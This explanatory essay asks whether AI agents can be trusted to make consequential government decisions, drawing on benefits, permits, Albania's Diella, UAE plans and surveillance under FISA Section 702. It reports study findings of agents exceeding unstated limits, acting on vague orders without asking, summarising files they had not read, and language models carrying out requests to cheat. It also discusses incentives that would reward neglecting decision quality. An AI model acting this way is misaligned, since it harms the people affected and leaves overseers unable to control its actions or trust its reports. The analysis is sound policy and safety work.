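# Can Advanced AI Systems Be Trusted to Make Consequential Decisions for the State on Their Own?

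## Background: what it means to let an AI system decide for the state

Public administration consists largely of decisions about particular people, such as whether a family receives housing support, whether a company may open a restaurant, or whether the police watch someone's phone. For most of the modern state's history, officials made these decisions, and computers later took over the record-keeping and some of the arithmetic. Artificial intelligence (AI) was first used mainly to advise officials. In 2025 and 2026, some governments announced AI systems that would make decisions themselves and carry them out.

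How much it matters that an AI system decides for the state depends on the decision. Misrouting office post does little harm. A consequential decision is an act of the state that changes someone's rights, liberty, money or exposure to force or surveillance, and the person affected usually cannot turn to another state instead.

An AI tool produces an output, such as a risk score or a draft letter, and a person decides what to do with it. An AI agent receives a goal, chooses its own steps and acts through other software with little supervision. For example, a tool might flag a claim as unusual for a benefits officer, while an agent told to clear the backlog of unusual claims could look up payroll records, write to the claimants, suspend payments and close the files.

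The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, compared existing definitions of agentic AI in *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) and identified the features that recur in them. Based on those features, agentic AI generally means a system of several coordinated AI agents that can split up a task, work together and pursue complex objectives by themselves over long periods, in settings too open-ended to script. A person sets the goal and the boundaries but does not direct each step (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, *Governing with agentic AI*, 2026). The number of agents matters less to a government than the fact that the system acts, and some researchers do not require more than one. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues,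 2026) counts any AI system that can pursue complex and general goals, act with autonomy and affect its environment.

### A ladder of delegation

Delegation means giving another person, body or system the authority to decide on one's behalf, and a government can delegate more or less of a decision. One common scheme sorts AI systems by whether they suggest, offload or supersede a human judgement. Rystrøm and colleagues credit this scheme to Roehl and Hansen and to König and Wenzelburger. A five-level scale shows in more detail what changes as a government delegates more.

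Suppose a woman on housing benefit declares her earnings for March. Her employer's payroll return shows 900 euros more than she declared, because the employer has just paid her overdue wages from the previous autumn. The benefits agency has to decide whether to stop her benefit and reclaim part of what it has paid.

| Rung | What the system does | What remains for an official |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Shows that the two figures differ by 900 euros | Finding out why, and choosing what to do |
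| Recommends | Proposes stopping the benefit and drafts the letter | Accepting, changing or dropping the proposal |
| Decides unless a person objects | Schedules the stop for Friday and carries it out if nobody intervenes | Spotting the case and blocking it in time |
| Decides, with later audit | Stops the benefit at once | Checking a sample of finished cases some months later |
| Decides alone | Stops the benefit, sends the letter and starts recovering the money | Nothing, unless the claimant complains |

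The biggest change comes when a system goes from recommending decisions to making them unless a person objects, because this changes what happens when nobody reviews a case. Suppose the system recommends stopping a claimant's benefit while her caseworker is off sick. She keeps the benefit until an official acts on the recommendation. Under the second arrangement, she loses the benefit because the caseworker isn't there to object. The software and its error rate may be the same in both cases.

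When a human only audits decisions afterwards, the check comes too late to help the claimant. An auditor who samples one file in fifty may well discover that the agency mishandles late wages, and may get the practice changed, but her file is probably not in the sample and her rent was due months ago. If the system decides alone, she is the only person with a reason to notice the mistake, and she has to work out what went wrong from a letter.

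These are formal arrangements, and in practice a system can gradually gain more authority than it was formally given. If an official approves every recommendation unread because there are too many of them, a system that is formally limited to recommending is in fact making the decisions.

The ladder also fits agents less well than tools. A tool gives one output, so an agency can say which rung it occupies. An agent looking into the 900 euros might query the woman's bank, check who else lives at her address and write to her landlord before it reaches the decision to stop her benefit. Each of these steps intrudes on her. An agency that requires a signature only for stopping the benefit has let the agent take all the earlier steps alone, perhaps without meaning to. Rystrøm and colleagues describe this as a shift from single decisions to a process of action, and argue that officials then need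 to monitor and intervene while the system is running, because evaluating it afterwards is too late.

### Discretion, and where software puts it

Discretion is the room for choice that remains when rules and instructions do not settle a case. Suppose the benefit regulation counts income in the month when the claimant receives it but lets the agency disregard "exceptional" payments, without saying whether late wages are exceptional. The agency then has discretion over whether to count them. Officials who deal with the public have always had a good deal of discretion.

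Michael Lipsky, an American political scientist, argued in his classic *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who meet the public face to face make policy in the course of applying it. They have too little time for their caseloads, their goals are vague or conflicting, and their supervisors see little of what they do. So they develop routines for deciding which claimants get a phone call, which explanations count and which files can wait. The public experiences those routines as the policy, so if most caseworkers in an office overlook wages that were reported late, that office in effect has a rule allowing late reports, whatever the legislature intended.

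Computers moved this discretion to the people who turn the regulation into code. The Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described the change in 2002 as one from street-level to system-level bureaucracy. Because code has to return an answer, a programmer must decide whether late wages count, and that decision applies to every claimant in the country. This makes treatment more uniform and easier to trace, but a bad choice also applies to everyone and may go unnoticed. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment, which looks neutral but may exclude women on maternity leave. They classify the benefits platforms of several US states, including Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS, as hand-coded systems of this sort, which use no machine learning. They note that the failures typically came from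 wrongly coded rules or from software that distorted the policy behind it. Software has been making decisions about people with little human attention for decades, and it caused harm before anyone called it AI.

Systems that learn from data shift the choice again, because nobody writes the rule. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, using a fairly simple statistical formula fitted to past child-welfare records. Auditors can at least read the weights in that formula. Even experts cannot usefully follow the logic that a neural network learns. With a large language model (a system trained on huge amounts of text, such as the one behind ChatGPT), an outside company has usually done the training, so the agency controls neither its training data nor its design.

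Agents bring discretion back to the individual case. An agent could read the payslip, see that the 900 euros cover October and November, and treat them as exceptional. Fixed code would do this only if a programmer had anticipated late wages. The agent might also treat the next claimant's late wages differently, for reasons that no one recorded. In this respect an agent resembles Lipsky's caseworker more than it resembles the benefits software of the past forty years, but its habits could affect decisions in every office at once rather than in just one. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that agents may take discretion away from human decision-makers and undermine accountability, the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and face consequences if it was wrong.

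### Four meanings of trust

Whether the benefits agency can trust such an agent depends on four questions, and a good answer to one is little evidence about the others.

Competence is the ability to get cases right. The agency can measure it, at least roughly, by running the agent on old files whose correct outcome it already knows. Good performance on other tasks is a poor substitute for that test. New York City's MyCity chatbot, built on outside companies' general-purpose models to guide business owners through local regulations, wrongly advised that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. Rystrøm and colleagues blame a lack of testing on the specific task. Testing is even more lacking for agents. They find no existing evaluation that accurately captures how well agents do administrative work, and agents' uneven abilities make it hard to predict which tasks will go wrong.

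Fidelity to the assigned purpose is what AI researchers call alignment, the degree to which a system pursues what its makers and users intend, including in situations they did not foresee. An agent could assess income flawlessly and still pursue the wrong goal. If its developers rewarded it for recovering money, it might learn to stop every doubtful claim, although the law requires the agency to pay everyone who qualifies. Testing the agent on old files may not reveal the problem, because both goals lead to the same decision in most ordinary cases and differ only in unusual ones or when the instruction is vague.

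Openness to correction means that officials can find out what the agent did, stop it and reverse the result. The agent must accept an interruption and not work around it, and the office needs legible records and someone with the authority to restore a payment on the same day. Correction can compensate for weak competence up to a point. An agency might sensibly accept more errors from an agent if they are quick and cheap to undo, as when it can repay a benefit. Correction can't compensate for errors that do permanent harm, such as wrongly reading a person's messages.

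Legitimacy is the quality that gives a decision-maker the right to bind others. A retired tax inspector may know the tax code better than anyone in the local office, but only inspectors with a lawful appointment, even mediocre ones, can issue binding assessments. Tests cannot establish whether an AI system may hold such a position, however low its error rate, because that is a matter for constitutions, statutes and political argument. People who agree entirely about what AI agents can do may still disagree about whether they should have that authority.

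### What governments have announced and what they run

Nearly all OECD governments have adopted AI in some form, according to the OECD working group, but AI agents are much rarer. Rystrøm and colleagues call agentic systems in government "still in their infancy" and offer Bürokratt, the Estonian state's chatbot, as an early example. Bürokratt began as a hand-coded program, and its developers are adding a language model so that it can answer complicated questions with information from state databases. Having it coordinate the agents of different government bodies remains a long-term vision.

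Governments are still at an early stage of working out what governing with agentic AI should look like in practice. The OECD working group brings together officials from different parts of the world to do this, under the OECD's committee of senior digital-government officials. Its members expect real value from the technology, but they also say, speaking for themselves and not for the OECD, that its capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements needed to keep it safe.

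In April 2026 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a far bolder plan to move half of government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, as aiming for "autonomous execution and decision-making". The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* quotes his post on X: "AI is no longer a tool. It analyses, decides ..." Taken literally, these statements describe the top of the ladder. But in his statement to the cabinet he also called AI an "executive partner to support decisions", which describes a system that recommends, and the announcement did not list the decisions that agents would take alone.

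Most of the reported progress since then is preparation. In May the project team was still identifying the requirements and mechanisms for the shift, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*. In August more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop that Huda Al Hashimi, one of the officials involved, described as the operational start. The news agency ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) gives Al Hashimi's formula as "Human leads, AI enables", which is much milder than the language used in April. In October Dubai, one of the seven emirates, opened its own programme, which will assess hundreds of cases across 33 government entities, according to The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026).

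Most recently, in late November, the federal cabinet approved a full strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, where government bodies can obtain AI models and exchange what they build. Gokulan, in *UAE's next AI leap* (2026), reports that 17 national and international partners joined the platform two days later. The strategy's targets include training 80,000 federal employees, cutting the time government operations take by at least half, and improving the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90 per cent. Mira, an AI assistant for government services, is due in March 2027. Gokulan gives no figure for services that agents already run, so the plan is evidence of what the UAE government intends, but not yet of how agents perform in government.

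The UAE's target is also a problem because it doesn't distinguish consequential decisions from routine ones. Half of all operations could mean address changes and licence renewals, or it could include cancelling people's residence permits. Dubai Media Office states that the government will assess ministers, directors general and whole entities on their ability to adopt the transformation and on how fast they implement the new standards. The prime minister's post on X added quality of implementation to the list, which helps, but a minister who kept an agent at the recommending stage because it misread unusual cases would still risk looking slow.

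Albania has gone furthest symbolically. Its AI "minister", Diella, started in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online services portal. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed it to his cabinet and spoke of gradually transferring public procurement decisions to it, which he said would eliminate opportunities for bribery, as IntelliNews reported in *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*. An animated figure in traditional dress then gave a speech to parliament that included the line "I may not be human, but I am constitutional," according to the German broadcaster DW. Critics saw this as theatre, and the Lowy Institute's *Albania's AI-generated minister* adopts the phrase "avatar democracy" for it and relays a concern that political avatars could become convenient scapegoats for unpopular decisions.

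Almost a year later, Diella had yet to take on its procurement role. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that Rama was saying Diella would eventually help to monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders. It adds that the government had promised Diella's decisions would be auditable but had not fully explained how tenders would be overseen. Diella's established use is therefore as a chatbot that helps people with online services, which sits on the bottom rung. The article also reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders. The investigation continues, and the tenders in question do not cover Diella's own development. The case still bears on fidelity, because a system that takes bribable officials out of procurement leaves the public relying on whoever builds and runs the system.

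Rama himself later told the United Nations General Assembly, in September 2026, that no machine has democratic legitimacy, and that every decision with public impact must have behind it a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can be held to account. *Rama* (2026), a report by the news outlet Zëri, covers the speech.

Two weeks later Albania's Constitutional Court rejected, by a majority, a challenge by 39 opposition lawmakers, who argued that the president's decrees on the new government had created a ministerial structure with no basis in the constitution or existing law. According to Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026), the court held that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers or accountability. It also found that the disputed provisions had no independent constitutional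 effect for it to review, that the lawmakers lacked standing to bring such a dispute, and that the case concerned no specific constitutional office-holder. The decrees therefore remain in force, on the basis that they gave no public power to an AI system. Tirana Times reports that one of them makes Rama directly responsible for Diella.

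## Why carrying out an instruction differs from making a decision

A government that uses AI agents can claim that people still make the decisions and the agents only carry them out. Whether this is true depends on how specific the instructions are. A clerk whose manager says to refund 40 euros to a named person is carrying out the manager's decision. If the manager says to refund fees "where appropriate", the instruction is underspecified, and the clerk has to decide who gets money.

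### Clearing a backlog

Suppose a city has a backlog of 1,200 building-permit applications, and 500 of them lack a document such as a drainage plan. The mayor's office gives an AI agent access to the files and tells it to clear the backlog. Officials may have more reason to give such orders in future, because AI makes applications easier to write. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) tracks submissions to 12 government services where officials or other reputable sources have linked a surge to AI. The data fit that explanation, but we can't tell from them how much of the increase AI caused.

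The agent first has to work out what the order means. "Clear" could mean that every applicant gets a final answer, or only that no application is past its legal deadline, and "the backlog" may or may not include the files that arrived this morning. The agent also has to weigh competing aims. The mayor presumably wants safe buildings and fair treatment as well as speed, but the order doesn't set how many extra weeks of waiting are acceptable for a careful fire-safety check.

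Some files will fit no category. For example, an applicant may have died while waiting, leaving a widow who still needs the wheelchair ramp he applied for. The agent could ask the mayor's office about her, but questions take up officials' time, and an agent that asks 500 of them will have cleared few files. It also has to decide when to stop. If it finds after 300 files that nearly all its refusals are going to one poor district, it must choose whether to carry on or to halt and report.

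The agent can comply with the order in at least three ways:

| Policy | What the agent does | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Decide each case on its merits | Requests the missing documents and checks all 1,200 plans | All applicants, who wait longer |
| Reject incomplete files | Refuses 500 applications at once and checks the other 700 | People who must reapply and rejoin the queue |
| Approve everything | Issues 1,200 permits in an afternoon | Neighbours, and whoever later lives in an unsafe building |

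Each policy brings the number of waiting applications to zero, so a mayor who watches only that number can't tell the policies apart. A city council would expect to debate a switch from one to another. Rejecting incomplete files does the most harm to people who can't afford an architect to assemble the paperwork. Even an agent that decides cases on their merits has to choose how long to wait for a drainage plan.

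### Why nobody can write a complete instruction

The mayor's office should probably tell the agent to request missing documents before refusing anyone, but it can't close every gap by lengthening the order. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why by likening the objectives designers set for AI systems to contracts.

In economics, a complete contract fixes the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world, so the agent never gains by departing from what the principal wants. Real contracts are far from complete. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. People can't foresee every circumstance, and writing a term for each one they do foresee often isn't worth the expense. Some conditions matter a great deal, but nobody can describe or verify them well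 enough for a court to enforce them. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, because they expect to know more later or to have a judge fill it.

The permit order has the same problems. The mayor's office didn't foresee the widow, and it could spend a year drafting rules while the queue doubled. It may want new buildings to suit their street, but nobody can define that precisely enough for a machine to check. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified objectives in AI are routine and largely unavoidable, and that researchers should stop treating them as accidents.

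Contracts between people work despite their gaps because people fill them from outside the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example in which a robot earns a reward only for moving boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over. A human mover whose contract also doesn't mention vases walks around it, because law and custom add an implied term about breakage, and she expects to pay for any damage or lose her reputation.

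The implied term also changes with the circumstances. If the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase, unless the patients believe it is sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore advise against building a fixed list of values into a machine. They want AI systems that can predict what a particular community would condemn.

Someone also needs the authority to decide cases the contract doesn't cover. Economists treat this authority as valuable and study which party should hold it. In the permit office, the mayor has given it to the agent, probably without noticing. Holding this authority is better evidence of who is deciding than signing the permit.

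Economists also warn that when part of a job is easy to measure and part is not, strong rewards for the measurable part draw effort away from the rest. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores spend more time on test preparation, so a fixed salary may produce better teaching. Developers who train a permit agent by rewarding it for closing files create a similar incentive to neglect the quality of its decisions.

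### What agents did with open-ended instructions

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) tested what AI agents do when public-service staff leave the task open. They built the records of four imaginary teams: a city allocating a participatory budget, a hospital planning its ward cover, a college assembling a course catalogue and a municipality monitoring its waterways. Each set contained matters that needed a decision and lay within the team's authority, such as a pending review or a gap in the data. The researchers could check the correct resolution against the files. Nothing changed during a run unless the agent changed it.

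Ten models worked through every scenario 15 times under each of four prompts, for a total of 2,400 runs. Three prompts were open-ended, such as "Do what you want." Under these, the agents read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. The fourth prompt asked for a short text file summarising the files in the directory. With this explicit task, 86.0% of runs produced something, but the agents opened the domain files in only half of them. Many agents therefore summarised records they had not read, which followed the instruction's wording but missed its obvious purpose.

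Few managers would tell an agent to do what it wants, so Kozachek and Srivastava added 600 runs with a more realistic prompt, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." Nine of the models behaved much as before, naming at least one pending matter in 59% of runs and working on one in 3.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replaced an older Claude model for these runs, worked on a pending decision in 87% of its runs. In 35% of its runs, it also wrote a file that contradicted the records. No other model wrote such a file under this prompt, partly because most of the others wrote little.

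The agents had no way to ask anyone a question. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it needed an instruction. An office might be quite happy with an agent that stopped at that point. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote this in 97% of its runs under the more realistic prompt, but usually went ahead without an instruction.

The models were no longer the strongest when the study appeared in November 2026. Several were small open models, and another was GPT-4.1-mini, so the percentages are a poor guide to what the best current agents would do. Because the files never changed, the agents may also have looked more passive than they would in an office where emails arrive and deadlines pass.

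Still, public bodies don't always choose the strongest model. The researchers' own university used the test to pick an assistant for admissions advice, from a shortlist narrowed by data-protection requirements. It chose Mistral-Small-2603, one of the least productive models, because none of the files that model wrote contradicted the records or consisted of boilerplate. People at the university had decided openly, before the system went into use, that a wrong document was worse than a missing one.

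### How vague goals affect the people who set them

The mayor's order was vague by accident, but a principal may also find vagueness convenient. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025).

Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported, so someone who saw a 2 and reported a 6 earned four cents more than they should have. In the first experiment, with 597 people, one group reported the rolls themselves and the others delegated the reporting to a simple program. Of those who delegated, some wrote a rule for each of the six rolls, others chose one of three example datasets to train the program, and the rest set a dial with seven positions from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

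| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules for the program | About 75% |
| Chose the program's training data | About 50% |
| Set a goal for the program | About 15% |

A second experiment with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same results. Köbis and colleagues attribute the results to people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes rules has to spell out that a 2 should be reported as a 6, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine.

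The 15% may exaggerate the effect, because any dial position short of full accuracy counted as cheating. The sums were also tiny, and the participants were members of the American public acting for their own gain, not officials. When another 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about 25% said they had asked for cheating, and such requests were no more common with machines than with human agents. The danger therefore seems to come more from goals that leave the method unstated than from AI itself. Public managers often set such goals. A mayor who would never sign an order to approve permits unread might readily set a target of zero waiting files by June.

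Köbis and colleagues also found that human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions that asked for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95% of such instructions in the die-roll task and about 60% in a similar task about declaring income for tax. These models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on the specific form of cheating, placed at the end of the user's instruction, which only works if somebody has foreseen that form.

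### Could better models simply infer what was meant?

A more capable agent might not need a complete instruction, because it would know that mayors don't want unsafe buildings, just as the mover knows about the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought the missing terms would have to come from law and custom, and language models have learned from a vast amount of text about both. This objection is right about some of the missing terms. A strong current model would probably not approve 1,200 permits in an afternoon, because nearly everyone would agree that the mayor didn't mean that.

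Other gaps concern facts that only the principal knows. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted details from the instructions for office and software tasks and ran agents on each altered version several times. Of 233 altered office tasks, the agents reliably inferred the missing information in 15 and failed every time in 146. The researchers favoured deleting details that seemed important and hard to guess, so agents should do better with ordinary instructions. Giving agents a tool for asking questions helped a lot. On one set of tasks with two details missing, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 38.7% of tasks without the tool and 80.6% with it.

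Asking helps only if the agent realises that something is missing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, on 48 tasks over 20,160 runs. With full instructions, the agents completed 77.0% of runs and kept to the limits on their actions in 98.7%. When the instructions left out the goal, completion fell to 13.8%, which a manager would notice. When the instructions left out the limits, the agents still completed 77.5% of runs but kept to the limits in only 4.7%.

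An agent can't be expected to obey a rule that nobody has told it about, and these agents were under no pressure to break one. Worryingly, though, their work looked finished and they rarely asked questions. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to every question the agents asked would have raised compliance to only 9.4%.

Agents may get better at asking for clarification. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports that models prompted to ask questions either asked every time or asked too vaguely to learn anything. Training a small model in both when and how to ask improved its results on question-answering tests.

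Better inference can't settle a choice among values that the person giving the instruction never made. If the mayor never considered whether people without architects should wait longer so that others can build sooner, the mayor had no intention on that point for the agent to infer, however capable the agent is.

It could instead try to work out what the residents want, but that may not settle the matter either. Suppose three equally large groups rank the permit policies. Applicants with complete files want speed, neighbours want as little building as possible, and applicants with incomplete files want a permit but fear that a court would cancel an unchecked one.

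| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with complete files | Approve everything | Reject incomplete files | Decide on merits |
| Neighbours | Reject incomplete files | Decide on merits | Approve everything |
| Applicants with incomplete files | Decide on merits | Approve everything | Reject incomplete files |

Two of the three groups prefer approving everything to rejecting incomplete files, two prefer rejecting incomplete files to deciding on merits, and two prefer deciding on merits to approving everything. Whichever policy the agent picks, a majority would prefer another. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings can always produce a consistent group ranking while meeting a few basic conditions, such as not letting one person dictate the result. Hadfield-Menell and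 Hadfield conclude from this work that any coherent measure of social welfare requires a collective judgement about which values to pursue. Deciding how much suspicion should justify watching someone also requires such a judgement.

Homelessness services, for example, currently put the most vulnerable households first, whereas medical triage often favours whoever would benefit most (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025, *Street-Level AI*). Both priorities are defensible, and both emerged from social and political processes. In an earlier experiment described in the paper, 458 people chose which of two households should get scarce transitional housing. Some choices favoured the more vulnerable household, and others favoured the one that would benefit more.

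Pokharel and colleagues had language models rank real households in St. Louis. The rankings differed between runs of the same model, between models, and from those of the official scoring systems. To protect confidentiality, they used only models they could run on their own machines, and stronger models may be more consistent. But a consistent model would apply the same priority every time, and somebody would still have to choose that priority.

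AI companies try to settle such conflicts in advance by writing long documents about how their models should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that force a trade-off between two legitimate values and gave them to twelve models. In over 70,000 cases, the responses diverged substantially across most of the models. When three models judged whether responses complied with OpenAI's published rules, any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time. These results show that detailed rules leave plenty of discretion, though not how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the requests to provoke them.

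If nobody in the city makes the choice, the agent's training in effect determines it. Developers commonly train models on judgements about which of two answers is better, and the people or systems making those judgements have to rank conflicting principles. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) examined two widely used sets of such judgements and found that annotators often ranked the principles arbitrarily. A permit agent may therefore favour speed over caution because of judgements made by people who were comparing chatbot answers and knew nothing about the city.

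The mayor's office can at least make the agent's choices visible. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that an agent given an order without its reason can't tell which departures from the wording serve the order's purpose. He also proposes that the agent record what would have changed each consequential choice. His main examples come from his own software projects, so they illustrate the idea more than they test it. In the permit office, the agent might record that it refused an application because the drainage plan was still missing after two requests, and that it would have waited if the applicant had replied to either. An official could then check whether it really does wait for applicants who reply, and the council could decide whether two requests are enough.

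## A worked case: deciding whom the state watches

Suppose the head of a security service in a country with 50 million adults orders an AI agent to find the people who are secretly helping a hostile foreign power, and to miss as few as possible. The order doesn't specify the surveillance scope, meaning whom the state watches, through which data, for how long and at what level of suspicion, so the agent would have to decide all of this itself. Unlike permit applicants, who get a letter if they are refused, most people under surveillance never learn of it.

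### Who makes these choices now

The United States makes a useful comparison because its government publishes much of the procedure. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, so investigators who want to intercept someone's calls inside the country generally need a court order based on probable cause, which means factual grounds for suspecting that person. But Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets intelligence agencies make American phone and internet companies hand over the communications of a foreigner abroad without an individual court order.

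The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, describes the steps in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). Each year the Attorney General and the Director tell a special court which categories of intelligence they want, such as counterterrorism. The court reviews those categories along with the rules for choosing targets, for searching the collected data, and for "minimisation", which limits how agencies use, keep and share information about Americans. Analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), not the court, pick the targets, one phone number or email address at a time. They must write down facts showing that the user is probably a foreigner abroad whose messages are likely to contain relevant intelligence. In 2025 there were an estimated 349,823 targets under section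 702, compared with 606 under FISA orders that required probable cause.

Congress let section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance continues under existing approvals. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that these stay in force until they expire. The court reportedly issued its latest one-year approval in March, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites an advocacy group's calculation that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, agencies would generally need a separate court order for each target.

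In mid-November Congress had not decided whether to attach a renewal of the law to the annual defence bill. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that prominent Democrats Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner were pushing for renewal before the new Congress takes office. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, writes that the new Democratic majority would probably reform the law.

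Surveillance scope consists of at least six decisions. The middle column below describes American practice, mostly under section 702.

| Decision | Who decides now | What an agent could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Which data to collect or buy | Senior officials propose categories and a court approves them; agencies decide what to buy | Which accounts to collect from, and which databases to combine |
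| Whom to flag | An analyst, who records reasons for each foreign target | Which behaviour counts as suspicious, and who fits |
| At what threshold | Congress and the court set a standard in words, and analysts interpret it | The exact score at which a person becomes a suspect |
| How far to follow contacts | An analyst, who must justify each new foreign target | How many steps to go, and which contacts to ignore |
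| How long to keep records | Court-approved rules, with a senior official able to extend the period | Which records to mark as valuable, so that they stay |
| When to pass on a name | The agency that wrote the report, which usually hides Americans' names and rules on requests to reveal them | Whose name reaches the police or immigration officers |

### Setting the threshold

An agent that scores everyone in the country must flag anyone above some cut-off score. Lowering the cut-off flags more of the people the service wants, but also more people who have done nothing. The figures here are illustrative and assume 5,000 real targets among the 50 million adults.

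| | Stricter setting | Looser setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real targets caught | 90% | 98% |
| Share of other people wrongly flagged | 0.1% | 1% |
| Real targets flagged | 4,500 | 4,900 |
| Other people flagged | 49,995 | 499,950 |
| Share of flagged people who are real targets | About 8% | About 1% |

The stricter setting flags only one in a thousand innocent people, yet about 92% of the people it flags are innocent, because innocent people outnumber targets by almost 10,000 to one. The looser setting finds 400 more targets but flags 449,955 more innocent people, or about 1,125 for each extra target.

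An agent ordered to "miss as few as possible" will choose the looser setting, because the order covers only missed spies, not people wrongly flagged. Nobody in the service has decided that catching one more spy is worth flagging 1,125 other people. Taken literally, the order would even justify flagging all 50 million adults, since that would miss nobody.

An 8% hit rate is still informative, because someone flagged at the stricter setting has about a one in 12 chance of being a target, compared with one in 10,000 for a randomly chosen adult. Many people might accept a flag that only prompted a brief check of records the service already held, but they would be less likely to accept one that led straight to a phone tap or a cancelled visa. A sensible threshold therefore depends on what happens to the people flagged, and the agent may be deciding that as well.

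More accurate AI would help, but it would have to be very accurate. A system that caught 90% of real targets could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 11,000 if half of the people it flagged were to be real targets.

The service would also struggle to measure its system's accuracy. *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, an essay in the online law journal Just Security, points out that when a model flags someone who never carries out an attack, the model may have been wrong or something may have prevented the attack. The table treats the error rates as known, but a real service could not.

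Staff costs used to force managers to think about the threshold. If an analyst needs half an hour for each flagged person, a year's reviews take about 14 analysts at the stricter setting and about 126 at the looser one. A manager who wanted the looser setting would have had to ask for 112 more analysts and explain why. If the agent reviews its own flags, the manager may never have to explain the choice.

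American law doesn't set a numerical threshold either. Under section 702, an analyst must reasonably assess that collecting from an account is likely to produce foreign intelligence, and two careful analysts could disagree about what that requires. An AI agent has to turn that standard into a cut-off, explicitly or implicitly, and then applies it to everyone it assesses.

### Following contacts

Investigators often look at a suspect's contacts, and then at those people's contacts. Suppose everyone has 40 contacts and no two people share any. One step from a single suspect reaches 40 people, two steps reach 1,600 and three steps reach 64,000. Starting from 100 suspects, three steps would reach 6.4 million people, about an eighth of the adults in the imaginary country.

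Real social circles overlap, which lowers these totals, but businesses such as pharmacies and delivery firms raise them by linking thousands of customers who have never met. Under its former bulk phone records programme, the NSA could follow calls three steps from a suspect's number until 2014, when President Obama reduced the limit to two.

Errors also spread along the chain. The stricter setting wrongly flagged 49,995 people, and following each of them for one step would bring in almost two million more, again assuming no overlap. An agent told to miss as few targets as possible has no obvious place to stop, because another step will probably reach at least one more.

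Section 702 partly restricts this. An agency must separately justify targeting each foreign contact, and it can't use section 702 to target an American at all. But when it collects a target's messages, it also gets the other side of each conversation, so it already holds some communications from contacts it hasn't targeted.

### Where American law leaves room

Agencies can search these stored messages for a particular American without a warrant if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. Since 2024, the law has also required FBI staff to write down a reason and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer, and the Justice Department must audit every such search within 180 days. Common Dreams reported that a federal district judge ruled that the FBI's searches trigger the Fourth Amendment's protections. Congress is still debating a proposed warrant requirement, which would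 protect only Americans.

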